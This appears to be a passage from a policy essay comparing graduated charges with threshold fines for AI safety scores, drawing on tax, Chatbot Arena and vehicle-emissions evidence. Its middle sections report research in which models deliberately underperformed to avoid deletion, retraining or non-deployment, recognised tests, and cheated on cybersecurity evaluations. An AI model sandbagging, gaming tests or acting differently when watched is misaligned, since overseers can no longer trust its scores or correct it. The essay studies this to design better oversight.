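| Threshold fine of €30m | 89.5, 88.3, 86.7 | 90, 90, 90 | 37.5 | 32.9 |

B and C improve as much as before under the charge and also add a point of shading. But under a threshold, shading replaces improvement, because the developer needs ten points in total and doesn't care whether they come from improvement or shading.

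Oddly, shading improves the outcome in the last row. The €30 million fine was too large for C, which had to spend €25 million to prevent €10 million of harm, and shading lets C skip the most expensive part of the improvement. Something similar happens with a €20 million fine. An honest C would pay it and stay at 80, but a C that can fake the last 3.3 points finds it worthwhile to make the first 6.7 points of improvement for real.

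Shading does far more damage when harm jumps at the standard, which is the case that favoured a threshold. Suppose each developer with a true score below 90 causes €30 million of harm. Without shading, the €30 million fine prevented all of it. With shading, all three developers report 90 but have true scores below that, so the harm is €90 million. The regulator could require a reported score of 95 to be sure of a true 90, but C would then need to spend €37.5 million, so the fine would have to rise above that amount.

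### How bunching tests work

Shading a score to clear a threshold at least leaves evidence in the form of *bunching*, an unusual concentration of reported scores just on the favourable side of the line. In the ten-developer example, about half of the reports are exactly 90 and none fall between 85.1 and 90.

Economists developed the test for this pattern mainly on tax data. Marx (2024), in *Dynamic Bunching Estimation with Panel Data*, describes the usual steps. The researcher sorts the reported figures into narrow bins and counts the figures in each. The researcher then sets aside the bins near the line, fits a smooth curve to the others and extends it across the gap to estimate what the counts would have been without the line. Any surplus over the curve on the favourable side is bunching, and a matching deficit on the other side supports the idea that people moved across the line.

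The closest evidence on the shape of a penalty comes from income tax records in Pakistan. In *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, Kleven and Waseem (2012) studied everyone who filed a personal income tax return from 2006 to 2008. Anyone who crossed into a higher bracket paid the higher rate on all their income, so the tax bill jumped at each boundary. Among the self-employed, reported incomes bunched below every boundary and thinned out above it. In 2008 a reform let wage earners choose a schedule in which the bill rose more steeply past certain incomes but never jumped. The bunching at the old boundaries disappeared. Small bumps sometimes appeared where the slope changed, but they were not statistically significant.

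A charge that starts at 90 also changes slope there, so it should leave a small bump too. Suppose forty services have true scores spread evenly from 80 to 100, or about two per point. Under the threshold fine, the bin from 90 to 91 would contain about 12 services instead of 2, which would almost never happen by chance. Under the charge, it would contain about 4, which would happen by chance one time in seven. Below 90, the charge moves every score by the same amount, so it leaves no pattern.

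Bunching does not prove manipulation, because a developer that really improves to 90 and stops there also adds to the bunch. Kleven and Waseem separated real responses from misreporting among wage earners by comparing the incomes people declared with the wages their employers reported, and concluded that about two-thirds of the response was real. A regulator could do the same by rerunning the test on the services that reported just over 90. If the new scores still bunch there, developers improved their models to reach the line. If the new scores scatter below 90, developers shaded the scores they reported.

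A lack of bunching doesn't prove honesty. About 90% of Pakistani wage earners just above a tax threshold stayed there, even though earning less would have left them with more money. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to adjustment costs and inattention. Large AI developers are probably more attentive to a €12 million fine, but random error in the test would spread out their scores. A developer that must accept the result of a single test will aim a point or so above 90 and score somewhere near that. Scores bunch sharply only when developers see their results before deciding what to report.

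Failing services can also vanish from the data. American charities bunch below an income limit for filing a simpler form, but Marx found that dropping out of the records, probably by filing late or not at all, was at least as important as bunching. An AI service that fails an entry test and never launches leaves the same kind of gap. China has enough registered services for a good bunching test around 90%, but its regulator publishes no scores. California's law covers too few developers for any statistical test to have much power.

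There is no established evidence that developers keep training runs just below the compute lines of 10²⁵ operations in the EU or 10²⁶ in California. They could easily do so, since they choose the amount of compute in advance. It would be difficult to show, though. Few models are near either line at any one time, and outsiders often have to estimate training compute, with errors that may be wider than the bunch they are looking for. (Researchers have had more to work with in fuel-economy and air-quality data.)

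### Reporting only the best result

The clearest evidence of AI developers shading a score comes from a popularity ranking, not a safety test. On the website Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into a rating for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the site let some developers test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The paper found no private tests by academic laboratories.

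They also measured the benefit directly by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. The gap is within the margin of error, so it is due to luck, but a developer allowed to keep the better rating would have gained four places. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the same ranking and had complained about its treatment, though the experiment with identical models doesn't depend on anyone's good faith.

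On a safety test of 1,000 questions, the best of 27 runs of one unchanged model would score about two standard errors, or roughly two points, above the model's true score. Meta's versions differed from one another, so part of its gain may have been real. Those two points could save a service at 88% the €12 million threshold fine, while under the charge they would save €2 million. Rerunning a test costs far less than either amount, which suggests that the first points of shading cost even less than m² ÷ 2.

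A developer can also raise a score by training the model on questions like those in the test. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a closely related test from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. A developer may do this without intending to deceive, and may believe the model has improved.

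### Models that underperform on purpose

The early evidence of sandbagging came from models instructed to do it. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that van der Weij and colleagues showed in 2024 that frontier models could underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critical review of such research, points out that the model was prompted to give a wrong answer whenever a correct one might provide dangerous information. The 2024 result therefore shows that a developer could make a model sandbag, but it provides little evidence about whether a model would choose to.

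Later experiments gave models a reason to do badly instead of ordering them to. *Lessons from a Chimp* also describes one in which researchers told a model that its goal was to advance mathematics and that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of its answers right. The model scored lower than it did without the warning and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, gave OpenAI's o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a failing set, according to *Evaluation Awareness*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS.

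*Propensities Please* (2026) set up a similar choice with data-analysis questions. The model read that it had answered 10 questions correctly so far, and that any model with more than 10 correct answers would get further training to remove its capacity for sabotage. The study concludes that a model might sandbag when it believes oversight is effective, but it doesn't show that any model is doing so on a real test.

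All three scenarios used a threshold penalty, where the model could lose its deployment, its abilities or its existence by giving one more correct answer. A developer just above a trigger threshold is in the same position. The scenarios can't show whether a model would sandbag less if the consequences grew gradually, but an experiment to test this would be inexpensive. They are also contrived, and in December 2025 AISI found limited evidence of sandbagging by current models outside controlled settings.

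A model must recognise a test before it can deliberately behave differently in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model tested scored highest, and developers have since released newer ones.

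This measures whether models can spot a test when asked to, not whether they wonder about it unprompted or act on the answer. But Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed how safely models behaved by altering the internal signals linked to recognising a test. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test 20% of the time early in its training and 80% of the time by the end. If a model behaves better when it notices a test, its safety score is too high, and the developer may not know it.

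### How well testers detect sandbagging

One test for sandbagging comes from psychologists who check whether patients are faking an impairment. Someone who knows nothing should get about 50 out of 200 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 30 would happen by luck less than once in a thousand tries, so it suggests that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) tried this test on small language models told to underperform. The models favoured options in particular positions rather than avoiding the right answers. The *Option-Order* study found that one such model, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F 58% of the time.

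An odd preference for certain answer positions could itself be a warning sign, but the evidence for this comes from small models following a crude instruction. A more basic limit is that the below-chance test would miss a model that lowers its score from 70% to 45% to stay under a 50% trigger, since 45% is still well above chance.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes the most realistic trial so far, a contest between two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest but had distracting habits. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbaggers by studying the models' answers and internal activity. It classified one of the five correctly, missed a sandbagger and wrongly flagged all three honest models. With another 80 hours and permission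 to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than coin tosses would on average.

Training on a single correct worked example from the same test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. It was a poor way to detect sandbagging because some models that weren't sandbagging improved too, but this hardly matters for a trigger threshold. The regulator wants to know what the model can do, so it can use the score after training without determining why the earlier score was lower. False alarms are a serious problem only if the regulator wants to punish someone for sandbagging.

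Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore than models that sandbag on their own. They also used only one team of testers and built both sandbaggers from the same model, so the exact success rates don't mean much.

Models can also raise a capability score by cheating. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) reports that every model it checked sometimes tried to break the rules of its cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. The rates ranged from 7.8% of 475 runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Successful cheating makes a model look more capable than it is and could push it over a trigger it hasn't really reached. Asking the models about their cheating didn't help much, since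 they described it as wrong less than half of the time. AISI relies on automated monitoring and on people reading the records, and it notes that outside testers under pressure to finish quickly may not have enough time for this.

### Secret and random cut-offs

If developers shade their scores just enough to reach the cut-off, a regulator might make the cut-off unpredictable. Suppose it keeps the €12 million fine but draws the cut-off uniformly at random between 85 and 95 after developers have reported. Each extra point reported in that range then lowers the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points and saves €1.2 million on average. Developers that care only about the average cost will shade by at most 1.2 points.

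This works because a random threshold acts like a graduated penalty. A charge of €1.2 million for each point below 95, up to €12 million, gives the same incentives without leaving it to chance whether a service at 90 pays €12 million or nothing. A secret but fixed threshold is weaker still, because developers can work it out from who pays and who doesn't.

Secrecy makes more sense for the contents of a test. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who knows which one is easier, while the employer doesn't. The worker concentrates on the easy task if they know how much each one counts, but a cautious worker spreads their effort to avoid a bad result if the employer picks the weights at random afterwards. The equivalent for an AI service would be not knowing whether this year's test will give more weight to medical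 advice or discrimination.

Uncertainty about the weights makes the worker bear more risk. Ederer and colleagues find that random weights are worse than known ones if the worker isn't cautious enough or has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer doesn't much need balanced effort. A large AI company may well be less cautious about a €12 million fine than a worker is about their wages. But regulators do want balance, since a service that is excellent at avoiding discrimination but gives terrible medical advice isn't safe.

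### Giving less weight to the score

Another reply is to make the penalty less sensitive to the score. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who sees only a figure that people can manipulate, at a cost that rises with the square of the change, as in the model above. They write the reported figure as:

x = η + m × β × γ

Here η is the figure a person would report with nothing at stake, β is how strongly the decision depends on the report, γ is how good that person is at gaming, and *m* is a constant (not the number of shaded points). A higher β leads to more gaming, and because people differ in γ, the reports become a worse guide to η.

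In their illustration, a naive decision-maker sets β at 1, and one who keeps revising the rule to fit the latest data ends up at 0.7. Committing to a lower value, such as 0.6, produces the most accurate decisions. Keeping that commitment takes discipline, because the lower value makes the reports more reliable, which tempts the decision-maker to rely on them more.

Frankel and Kartik consider only accuracy, but a safety penalty must also give developers an incentive to improve, and a lower charge weakens that incentive. For developers A, B and C, the charge that minimises total cost falls from €1 million to about €0.78 million per point once developers can shade their scores. Lowering the charge to that level saves only €0.2 million. Their argument is much more useful against a cliff, which puts enormous weight on the score near 90 and none elsewhere.

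### Independent tests and penalties for misreporting

China's standard lets a service provider carry out its own safety assessment. An independent tester with its own questions makes a score harder to shade. Tax evidence suggests that this independence matters, since Kleven and Waseem note that people rarely evade tax on income that someone else reports.

If independent testing makes every shaded point four times as expensive, the most a developer would shade its score under the €12 million threshold fine falls from 4.9 points to 2.4. Under the charge, it falls from 1 point to 0.25. Shading falls less under the threshold because reaching it still avoids the whole fine. Independent testing alone doesn't stop a model from recognising a test, so the questions also need to look like ordinary use, and for capability tests the tester needs permission to train the model.

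A regulator can penalize misreporting separately, and the penalty should have the same shape as the gain from misreporting. Suppose audits check one developer in four and always detect shading. Under the charge, each shaded point saves €1 million, so a misreporting penalty of €4 million per point removes the whole gain. The same penalty hardly helps under the threshold fine, where it cuts the maximum shading only from 4.9 points to 4. A developer at 89.9 still gains €12 million by hiding a tenth of a point. To deter that developer, the regulator needs a fixed penalty of €48 million for any amount of misreporting.

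Real audits won't reveal all shading. If a developer reports 90 and an auditor's own 1,000 questions give 89, the difference is well within random error. Confirming a one-point gap with reasonable confidence would take about 7,200 questions in each test, whereas 1,000 are enough to detect a gap of 4.9 points. The small amounts of shading that a charge produces are therefore hard to prove in any single case, and they also leave no bunch in the scores.

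It is easier to prove that a developer hid a test than to prove that a developer's score is a point too high. The regulator can require developers to register each test before running it and to submit every result. Singh and colleagues make a similar proposal for Chatbot Arena, which would publish all scores and forbid developers to withdraw them. Any unregistered run in the computer logs would then be a breach, whatever its result. EU and Californian law already punish certain misleading statements, so the rule would mainly have to specify what a complete report contains. The rule would not cover a model that sandbags without its developer's knowledge. Fining a developer for that would be hard to justify when expert testers failed to identify a model that was sandbagging after 160 hours of looking.

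## Penalties in vehicle and carbon emissions rules

Emissions regulators have used threshold and graduated penalties for about fifty years, including charges per gram, taxes that rise in steps, bans on sale, and mixtures of these. Unlike with safety scores, lower emissions scores are better, so a firm breaches the standard by exceeding it.

### Europe's charge per gram

Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2025), a carmaker has a yearly target for the average CO₂ emissions of the new cars it registers. A maker that misses its target pays:

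charge = €95 × excess in grams per kilometre × number of new cars registered

A company that registers a million cars averaging 98 g/km against a target of 95 therefore owes €285 million. This is the graduated penalty P = *k* × *d*, multiplied by the number of cars.

From 2012 to 2018, the charge was lower for the first three grams of excess. A maker paid €5 per car for the first gram, €15 for the second, €25 for the third and €95 for each further gram. The table shows the total charge for a maker with a million cars.

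| Excess (g/km) | Charge in 2012–2018 (€m) | Charge since 2019 (€m) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95 |
| 3 | 45 | 285 |
| 5 | 235 | 475 |
| 10 | 710 | 950 |

The older scale protected makers from large bills for small misses, as a tolerance margin does, but without a sudden jump in the penalty where the margin ends. However, it gave makers near the target only a weak incentive to reach it. A maker one gram over saved only €5 per car by closing the gap, so a maker that had to spend €50 per car to remove each of the last three grams would have stopped three grams over the target. The lower rates were little used, because the average new car in 2015 had an official rating of about 120 g/km against an EU target of 130.

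The full €95 charge is steep. A car driven 200,000 km over its life emits an extra 0.2 tonnes of CO₂ for each extra gram per kilometre, so the charge equals €475 per tonne, more than four times the EU carbon market's 2023 peak price. A near miss is still affordable. Volkswagen announced in January 2021 that it had missed its 2020 target by about half a gram per kilometre and expected to pay a little over €100 million, or about €47.50 per car.

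Makers can also pool their fleets, and the European Commission then treats them as one company. Fiat Chrysler paid Tesla to share a pool. A buyer would not pay more than €95 per gram per car to join a pool, since it could pay the Commission that amount instead. Pooling also gives a maker that is already below its target a reason to keep improving, because other makers may pay to pool with it. A charge alone gives makers no reason to improve once they meet the standard.

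The charge has stayed at €95, while legislators have adjusted the score in many ways. In 2020 a car emitting less than 50 g/km counted as two cars in its maker's average. Makers can still claim up to 6 g/km for approved technologies whose savings the standard test does not capture, which is worth up to €570 per car at €95 a gram. An AI developer might likewise find it easier to argue for a credit on its score than for a lower charge.

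### Three years to hit one target

In June 2025, halfway through the first year of a stricter target, the EU made its largest recent concession by deciding to judge each manufacturer on its average emissions for 2025 to 2027 instead of on each year separately.

Suppose a maker sells a million cars a year, has a target of 94 g/km throughout, and records 100 g/km in 2025, 94 in 2026 and 88 in 2027. Under the yearly rule, it would owe €570 million for 2025 and get nothing back for beating the target in 2027. Under the averaging rule, it would owe nothing because the good year offsets the bad one. This is close to the symmetrical treatment that Calfee and Craswell recommended for measurement error.

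Averaging across years also has drawbacks. In *An Amendment to the CO2 Standards for New Passenger Cars and Vans* (2025), ICCT, a clean transport research group, expects manufacturers to miss the 2025 target and make up for it later. It concludes that averaging in effect delays the target and leaves more combustion cars on the road. The change also penalized, in a sense, the companies that had prepared for 2025 on time, because the advantage they had paid for lost much of its value.

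In late 2026 the averaging rule still applies, and no maker has yet owed a charge under the stricter target. The Council of the EU specified that the assessment comes at the end of the three years, and makers have until 31 December 2027 to form pools for 2025 and 2026. A maker that was 6 g/km over in both years would have to come in 12 g/km under in 2027 to pay nothing. If it can't achieve that, it still saves €95 per car for every gram it cuts in 2027, because the bill depends on the total excess over all three years. A threshold fine on the three-year average would give such a maker no reason to cut emissions in 2027.

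### Gaming under the charge

In *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation* (2021), Mathias Reynaert studied how carmakers responded to the European standard. They had four ways to lower their average emission rating: change prices to sell more of their cleaner models, make smaller cars, fit better technology, or game the test. Official ratings fell by 14%, and Reynaert found that technology and gaming explained the whole fall.

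Carmakers could game the old laboratory test without fraud. They could pump the tyres hard, fully charge the battery and test a car without its heavier options. *From Laboratory to Road*, a series of ICCT reports, compared official ratings with fuel use on real roads. The gap grew from about 8% in 2001 to 39% in 2017. At that gap, a car rated at 120 g/km really emits about 167 g/km.

Reynaert's data end in 2011, a year before the first charges applied, so they show makers preparing for a charge they knew was coming. The result still counts against the hope that a graduated penalty will keep scores honest. As in the earlier model of shading, every maker above its target gained from each gram it could take off its rating, and there was no sudden jump in the penalty to make ratings cluster suspiciously. The evidence had to come from a second measurement that the makers didn't control.

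European law now requires new cars to carry devices that record their fuel and energy use, and national authorities must check cars in service for any strategy that artificially improves test results. The European Commission also has until 31 December 2026 to publish a method for using real-world data to correct each maker's average emissions figure, starting in 2030. If legislators adopt it, a maker will gain much less from a laboratory result that understates its cars' emissions. AI regulators could similarly compare a service's test score with a sample of its answers to real users.

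### American fuel economy fines

America's Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) rules, which date from a 1975 law, used the same design at a lower price:

fine = rate × shortfall in tenths of a mile per gallon × number of vehicles

The penalty rate was $5.50 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard for about two decades, then $14 for the 2019 model year and slightly more after that. A maker that sold 500,000 cars and fell 2 miles per gallon short would have owed $55 million at the old rate and $140 million at the $14 rate.

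European luxury brands, including BMW, Mercedes-Benz and Porsche, paid fines for years rather than meet the standards, while the large American makers long treated missing the standards as a breach of the law that they ought to avoid. The American makers later became more willing to pay. Stellantis, which owns Chrysler, paid $190.7 million for the 2019 and 2020 model years on top of roughly $400 million for earlier ones, and General Motors paid $128.2 million, according to Just Auto. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Regulatory Tracker* explains that profits on vehicles with poor fuel economy were large enough to absorb the fines, which is why the Obama administration tried to raise them.

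These fines differ from Europe's mainly in price. A car that does 25 miles per gallon and covers 150,000 miles would burn about 250 more gallons if it did one mile per gallon less, emitting another 2.2 tonnes of CO₂. The old fine for that shortfall was $55, or about $25 per tonne. At the $14 rate, the fine is $140, or about $63 per tonne, compared with €475 in Europe.

The old rate was still higher than the cost of complying for many makers. In *Using Loopholes to Reveal the Marginal Cost of Regulation* (2011), Soren Anderson and James Sallee studied a credit for cars that could run on ethanol, a fuel few drivers ever bought. Makers earned the credit by fitting cheap parts, so Anderson and Sallee could infer the cost of real improvements from how much makers were willing to spend on it. They put that cost at $9 to $27 per vehicle for each mile per gallon, well under the $55 fine. Firms paid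 the fine where their own costs were unusually high, which is how a price is supposed to work. Makers also used the credit in place of real improvements wherever it was cheaper.

Congress ended the fines in July 2025. A note from the law firm Sidley, *Congress Eliminates Corporate Average Fuel Economy (CAFE) Penalties*, explains that the new law set the maximum penalty at $0.00 but left the standards and the rest of the statute in place. Shepardson (2025), in *US tells automakers they face no fuel economy penalties*, reported that regulators then told automakers they would face no fines for any model year back to 2022. In December, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces the Reset of Corporate Average Fuel Economy* (2025) announced plans to loosen the standards.

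A graduated penalty is easy to repeal in this way because setting one number to zero removes it. The same is true of a fixed fine. Congress made the change in a large budget law, where fines fit because they raise revenue, and never had to vote on whether cars should be efficient. A ban on selling cars that fail is harder to remove quietly, because someone has to permit their sale. The repeal also hurt makers that had beaten the standard, because the credits they could sell to other makers were worth no more than the fines those credits avoided.

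### Steps in a fuel economy tax

A second American rule, the gas guzzler tax, charges carmakers for low fuel economy in bands. It applies to individual car models and rises from zero at 22.5 miles per gallon or better to $7,700 per car below 12.5. If a model's rating drops from 22.5 to 22.4, its maker pays $1,000 more per car, and each of the ten later steps adds between $300 and $1,300.

In *Car Notches* (2012), James Sallee and Joel Slemrod examined fuel economy ratings near these steps and similar ones in a Canadian scheme of taxes and rebates. They found more models than expected just on the favourable side of each step, because makers were adjusting cars by tenths of a mile per gallon to reach it. Makers did the same for the fuel economy labels on new cars, which round to whole numbers, so a car at 24.5 could advertise 25.

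Some of these adjustments were real, such as a small change to the gearing or the weight. They are still a poor use of engineers' time, because an improvement of a tenth of a mile per gallon has the same small public benefit whether or not it moves a car into a lower tax band. A straight-line tax that reached the same $7,700 at 12.5 miles per gallon would fall by $77 for each tenth, instead of by up to $1,300 at the edge of a band and nothing elsewhere. Firms still respond to the smaller jumps in a banded schedule, which is a reason to keep the bands narrow.

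Steps in the standard cause the same problem as steps in the penalty. Japan used to set a separate fuel economy target for each weight class, with easier targets for heavier cars. Koichiro Ito and James Sallee, in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation* (2018), found that cars bunched just above the weights at which the target became easier. They estimated that manufacturers had made about a tenth of Japanese cars heavier to qualify for an easier target, by 110 kg on average. An AI rule with an easier standard for, say, smaller models would encourage developers to aim for the easier class.

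### A fine that doesn't settle the debt

The EU's carbon market requires power stations, factories and airlines to hand over one allowance for every tonne of CO₂ they emit. An operator that falls short pays a fine of €100 for each missing allowance, an amount that has risen with inflation since 2013, and must still hand over the missing allowances the following year. If allowances cost €80, an operator 10,000 tonnes short pays a fine of €1 million, before the inflation adjustment, and spends another €800,000 on the allowances it owes.

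The fine is graduated, but an operator that pays it must still surrender the missing allowances. Failing to comply therefore costs €100 per tonne more than complying, whatever the market price. Without this second duty, €100 would be a ceiling on the price of carbon. If allowances cost €150, every operator would do better to pay the fine and emit as much as it liked. Operators covering more than 99% of emissions comply in a typical year.

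An AI developer can't undo last year's harmful answers by handing something over. The nearest equivalent would be to charge the developer for the shortfall and require it to reach the standard by a fixed date, so that it couldn't keep paying to stay at a score of 85.

The carbon rule also has a cliff at its deadline for handing over allowances. The Swedish paper company Billerud had enough allowances to cover its 2006 emissions but failed to hand them over by 30 April 2007. Sweden fined two Billerud mills for about 53,000 tonnes at the rate then in force, €40 a tonne, for a total of a little over €2 million. Billerud argued that it had caused no excess emissions and had made an administrative mistake. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that the fine still applied and that national courts couldn't reduce it. A regulator that removes the cliff at a score of 90 can still leave one at the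 reporting deadline. A small charge for each day late would be enough there.

### Certificates and the Volkswagen software

Pollutants that harm people directly, such as nitrogen oxides (NOx), mostly come under pass-or-fail rules. American manufacturers need a certificate of conformity from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they can sell a vehicle or engine. The EPA refuses a certificate to any model that exceeds the limits, whether by 1% or by a factor of ten.

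Volkswagen struggled to build a cheap, fuel-efficient diesel car that met the American NOx limit. It wrote software that recognised the laboratory test from clues such as the position of the steering wheel, and fully ran the emission controls only during the test. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. The EPA made the case public in September 2015. Volkswagen later pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the United States and paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, and it spent far more on buying back and repairing cars.

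The all-or-nothing certificate surely made the temptation greater, since a partial solution earned nothing. It is less clear that a graduated charge would have prevented the fraud. The earlier model assumed that each further point of shading costs more than the last. But once engineers have written software to hide emissions, hiding 40 times the limit costs no more than hiding twice the limit. A company facing a charge per gram would have gained from the same program, and would have used it to hide the entire excess. When one trick can falsify the whole score, the shape of the penalty matters much less than the chance of getting caught. The same applies to an AI model that behaves well only when it recognises a test.

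Volkswagen was caught because researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, ran a different test. They put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. Two of the cars, both Volkswagens, emitted between 5 and 35 times the limit.

### An allowance for error in road tests

The EU then made road tests part of its own approval process, and had to decide how much error to allow for. The limit for diesel cars was 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. Portable instruments are less accurate than a laboratory, and traffic and weather vary. The Commission therefore multiplied the limit by a "conformity factor":

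highest permitted road result = conformity factor × 80 mg/km

The factor was 2.1 at first, which let a car emit 168 mg/km on the road. A second stage set it at 1.5, or 120 mg/km. Later amendments cut it to 1.43 and then to 1.1, or 88 mg/km, as the instruments improved.

This tolerance margin raised the penalty threshold from 80 to 168 but did not make the penalty graduated. The 0.5 margin in the second-stage factor was the Commission's allowance for instrument error, and the rest of the original 1.1 margin gave manufacturers time to adapt.

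Paris, Brussels and Madrid sued, arguing that the Commission had weakened a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. The General Court agreed in December 2018, holding that the Commission could write the test procedure but couldn't use it to raise the limit. It annulled the factors but left them in force for a transitional period. In January 2022 the Court of Justice overturned that judgment without deciding whether the factors were lawful, because the rule didn't affect the cities directly enough for them to sue.

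The General Court's reasoning still suggests that agencies should be careful when they allow a margin below a legal standard. If a legislature sets a standard of 90% and an agency fines only services below 85%, critics can fairly say that the agency has changed the standard. The margin is easier to defend if it follows from a published estimate of the test's error and shrinks as the test improves. Any extra time for developers to adapt should be in a separate provision with an end date.

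### Blue-sky days in Chinese cities

Threshold rules can distort figures even without fines. Chinese cities used to report a daily air pollution index, and a day with an index of 100 or less counted as a "blue-sky day". The number of blue-sky days affected how superiors judged local officials and whether a city could win an environmental title.

In *Effortless Perfection* (2014), Dalia Ghanem and Junjie Zhang tested the cities' reports from 2001 to 2010 for bunching at 100. In about half of the cities, reports of PM10, a measure of airborne particles, showed a suspicious break at 100. Suspicious reports were most common on days when they would have been hardest for outsiders to detect.

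The break identifies manipulation near the threshold, but the cities' figures were also wrong further from it. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2022) found that reported PM10 rose by 35% immediately, and stayed higher, when the government replaced local reporting with automatic monitors. That is far more than cities could have hidden by reporting 101 as 99. A bunching test can therefore easily show that a threshold is corrupting reports, but it measures the extent poorly. China's 90% test for AI services lets providers assess themselves, as cities did before the automatic monitors.

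### Paying to sell an engine that fails

American law combines graduated and threshold penalties for heavy truck engines. A manufacturer whose engine misses a new standard may still get a certificate by paying a *nonconformance penalty* on each engine, as long as the engine's emissions stay below an upper limit. Above that limit, the manufacturer can't sell the engine.

Congress created these penalties in 1977 because it wanted strict standards that would force firms to develop new technology. Such a standard may drive a company out of business if its engineers are a year late, and a cautious regulator might respond by setting weaker standards. Letting late firms pay a penalty and stay in business meant the EPA could set stricter standards. Congress also required the penalty to depend on how far the engine exceeds the standard, increase over time, and remove any competitive disadvantage to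 firms that comply.

EPA's *Nonconformance Penalties for On-Highway Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines* (2012) shows how the agency calculated the penalty. The standard was 0.20 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour, a unit of engine work, and the upper limit was 0.50. The agency estimated the cost of cutting an engine's emissions from 0.50 to 0.20, using an engine that was unusually expensive to improve. That cost, $3,775, became the penalty at the upper limit. The penalty rises in a straight line between the two levels, as Transport Topics' *EPA Raises Navistar Fines* (2012) explains.

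| NOx (grams per horsepower-hour) | Penalty per engine, model year 2012 |
|---|---|
| 0.20 | $0 |
| 0.21 | about $126 |
| 0.30 | $1,259 |
| 0.40 | about $2,517 |
| 0.50 | $3,775 |
| 0.51 | No certificate, so no sale |

The penalty at the upper limit was due to rise by several hundred dollars a year and could have passed $5,000 by 2015. It depends on the engine's emission level, which the EPA can measure by testing engines from the production line. That level becomes the engine's legal limit. A maker that pays the penalty for a level of 0.30 is liable for repairs and recalls if its engines emit more than that in use, so it gains little from declaring too low a figure.

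The regulator bases the penalty's slope on the cost of compliance rather than the harm from the extra NOx. This protects competitors that comply, because a firm saves nothing by failing. It also requires the regulator to know what compliance costs, which a charge based on harm would not.

### Navistar and *Mack Trucks v. EPA*

The 0.20 standard, issued in 2001, required a 95% cut in NOx and took full effect in 2010. Most manufacturers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a system that treats the exhaust with a chemical fluid. Navistar chose instead to recirculate exhaust gas through the engine, and didn't reach 0.20. It stayed in business by using emission credits saved from earlier years. In October 2011 it told the EPA that the credits would run out during 2012.

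The EPA thought Navistar might have only three or four months of emission credits left. On 31 January 2012, without the usual public comment period, it issued an interim rule that let any maker of heavy diesel engines sell engines emitting up to 0.50 grams of NOx per horsepower-hour, for a maximum penalty of $1,919 each. Mack, Volvo and other competitors, which had paid for the compliant technology, challenged the rule in court.

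Navistar's competitors won in June 2012, when the D.C. Circuit struck down the interim rule in *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The judges held that the agency had no good reason to skip public comment, because there was no emergency beyond Navistar's own finances. They adopted the competitors' description of the rule's only purpose, "to rescue a lone manufacturer from the folly of its own choices". They added, without deciding the point, that such penalties were probably not meant for a firm that had declined to use a technology already on the market.

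That remark raises the hardest question about the hybrid, which is whether a firm may choose to pay. In an earlier case, Caterpillar, another engine maker, argued that manufacturers needed to know the penalty in advance so that they could weigh it against the cost of complying. The court rejected this argument. It held that the penalties exist for firms that have made every effort to comply and failed, and that engineers should ask whether they can comply, not whether paying is cheaper. The law treats the penalty schedule as relief for firms that can't meet the standard, not as a price that any firm may choose to pay.

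The EPA replied that Navistar had tried to comply and had failed for technical reasons. The standard limits emissions and leaves the method to the manufacturer. If a firm lost access to the penalties by choosing an unusual method, manufacturers would copy the first technology that worked instead of looking for a better one. This argument is reasonable, but the distinction is hard to apply because a firm that gambled on a cheaper method looks much the same from outside as one that was unlucky with a promising method.

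Competitors had also complained that a maximum penalty of $1,919 was too low. The EPA's final rule of September 2012 raised it to $3,775, mainly because commenters had supplied better figures for the price of fuel and exhaust fluid. The agency's first estimate of compliance costs was therefore too low by a factor of about two, even though it had regulated the industry for decades. It would probably do no better at estimating the costs of AI developers, which change every few months.

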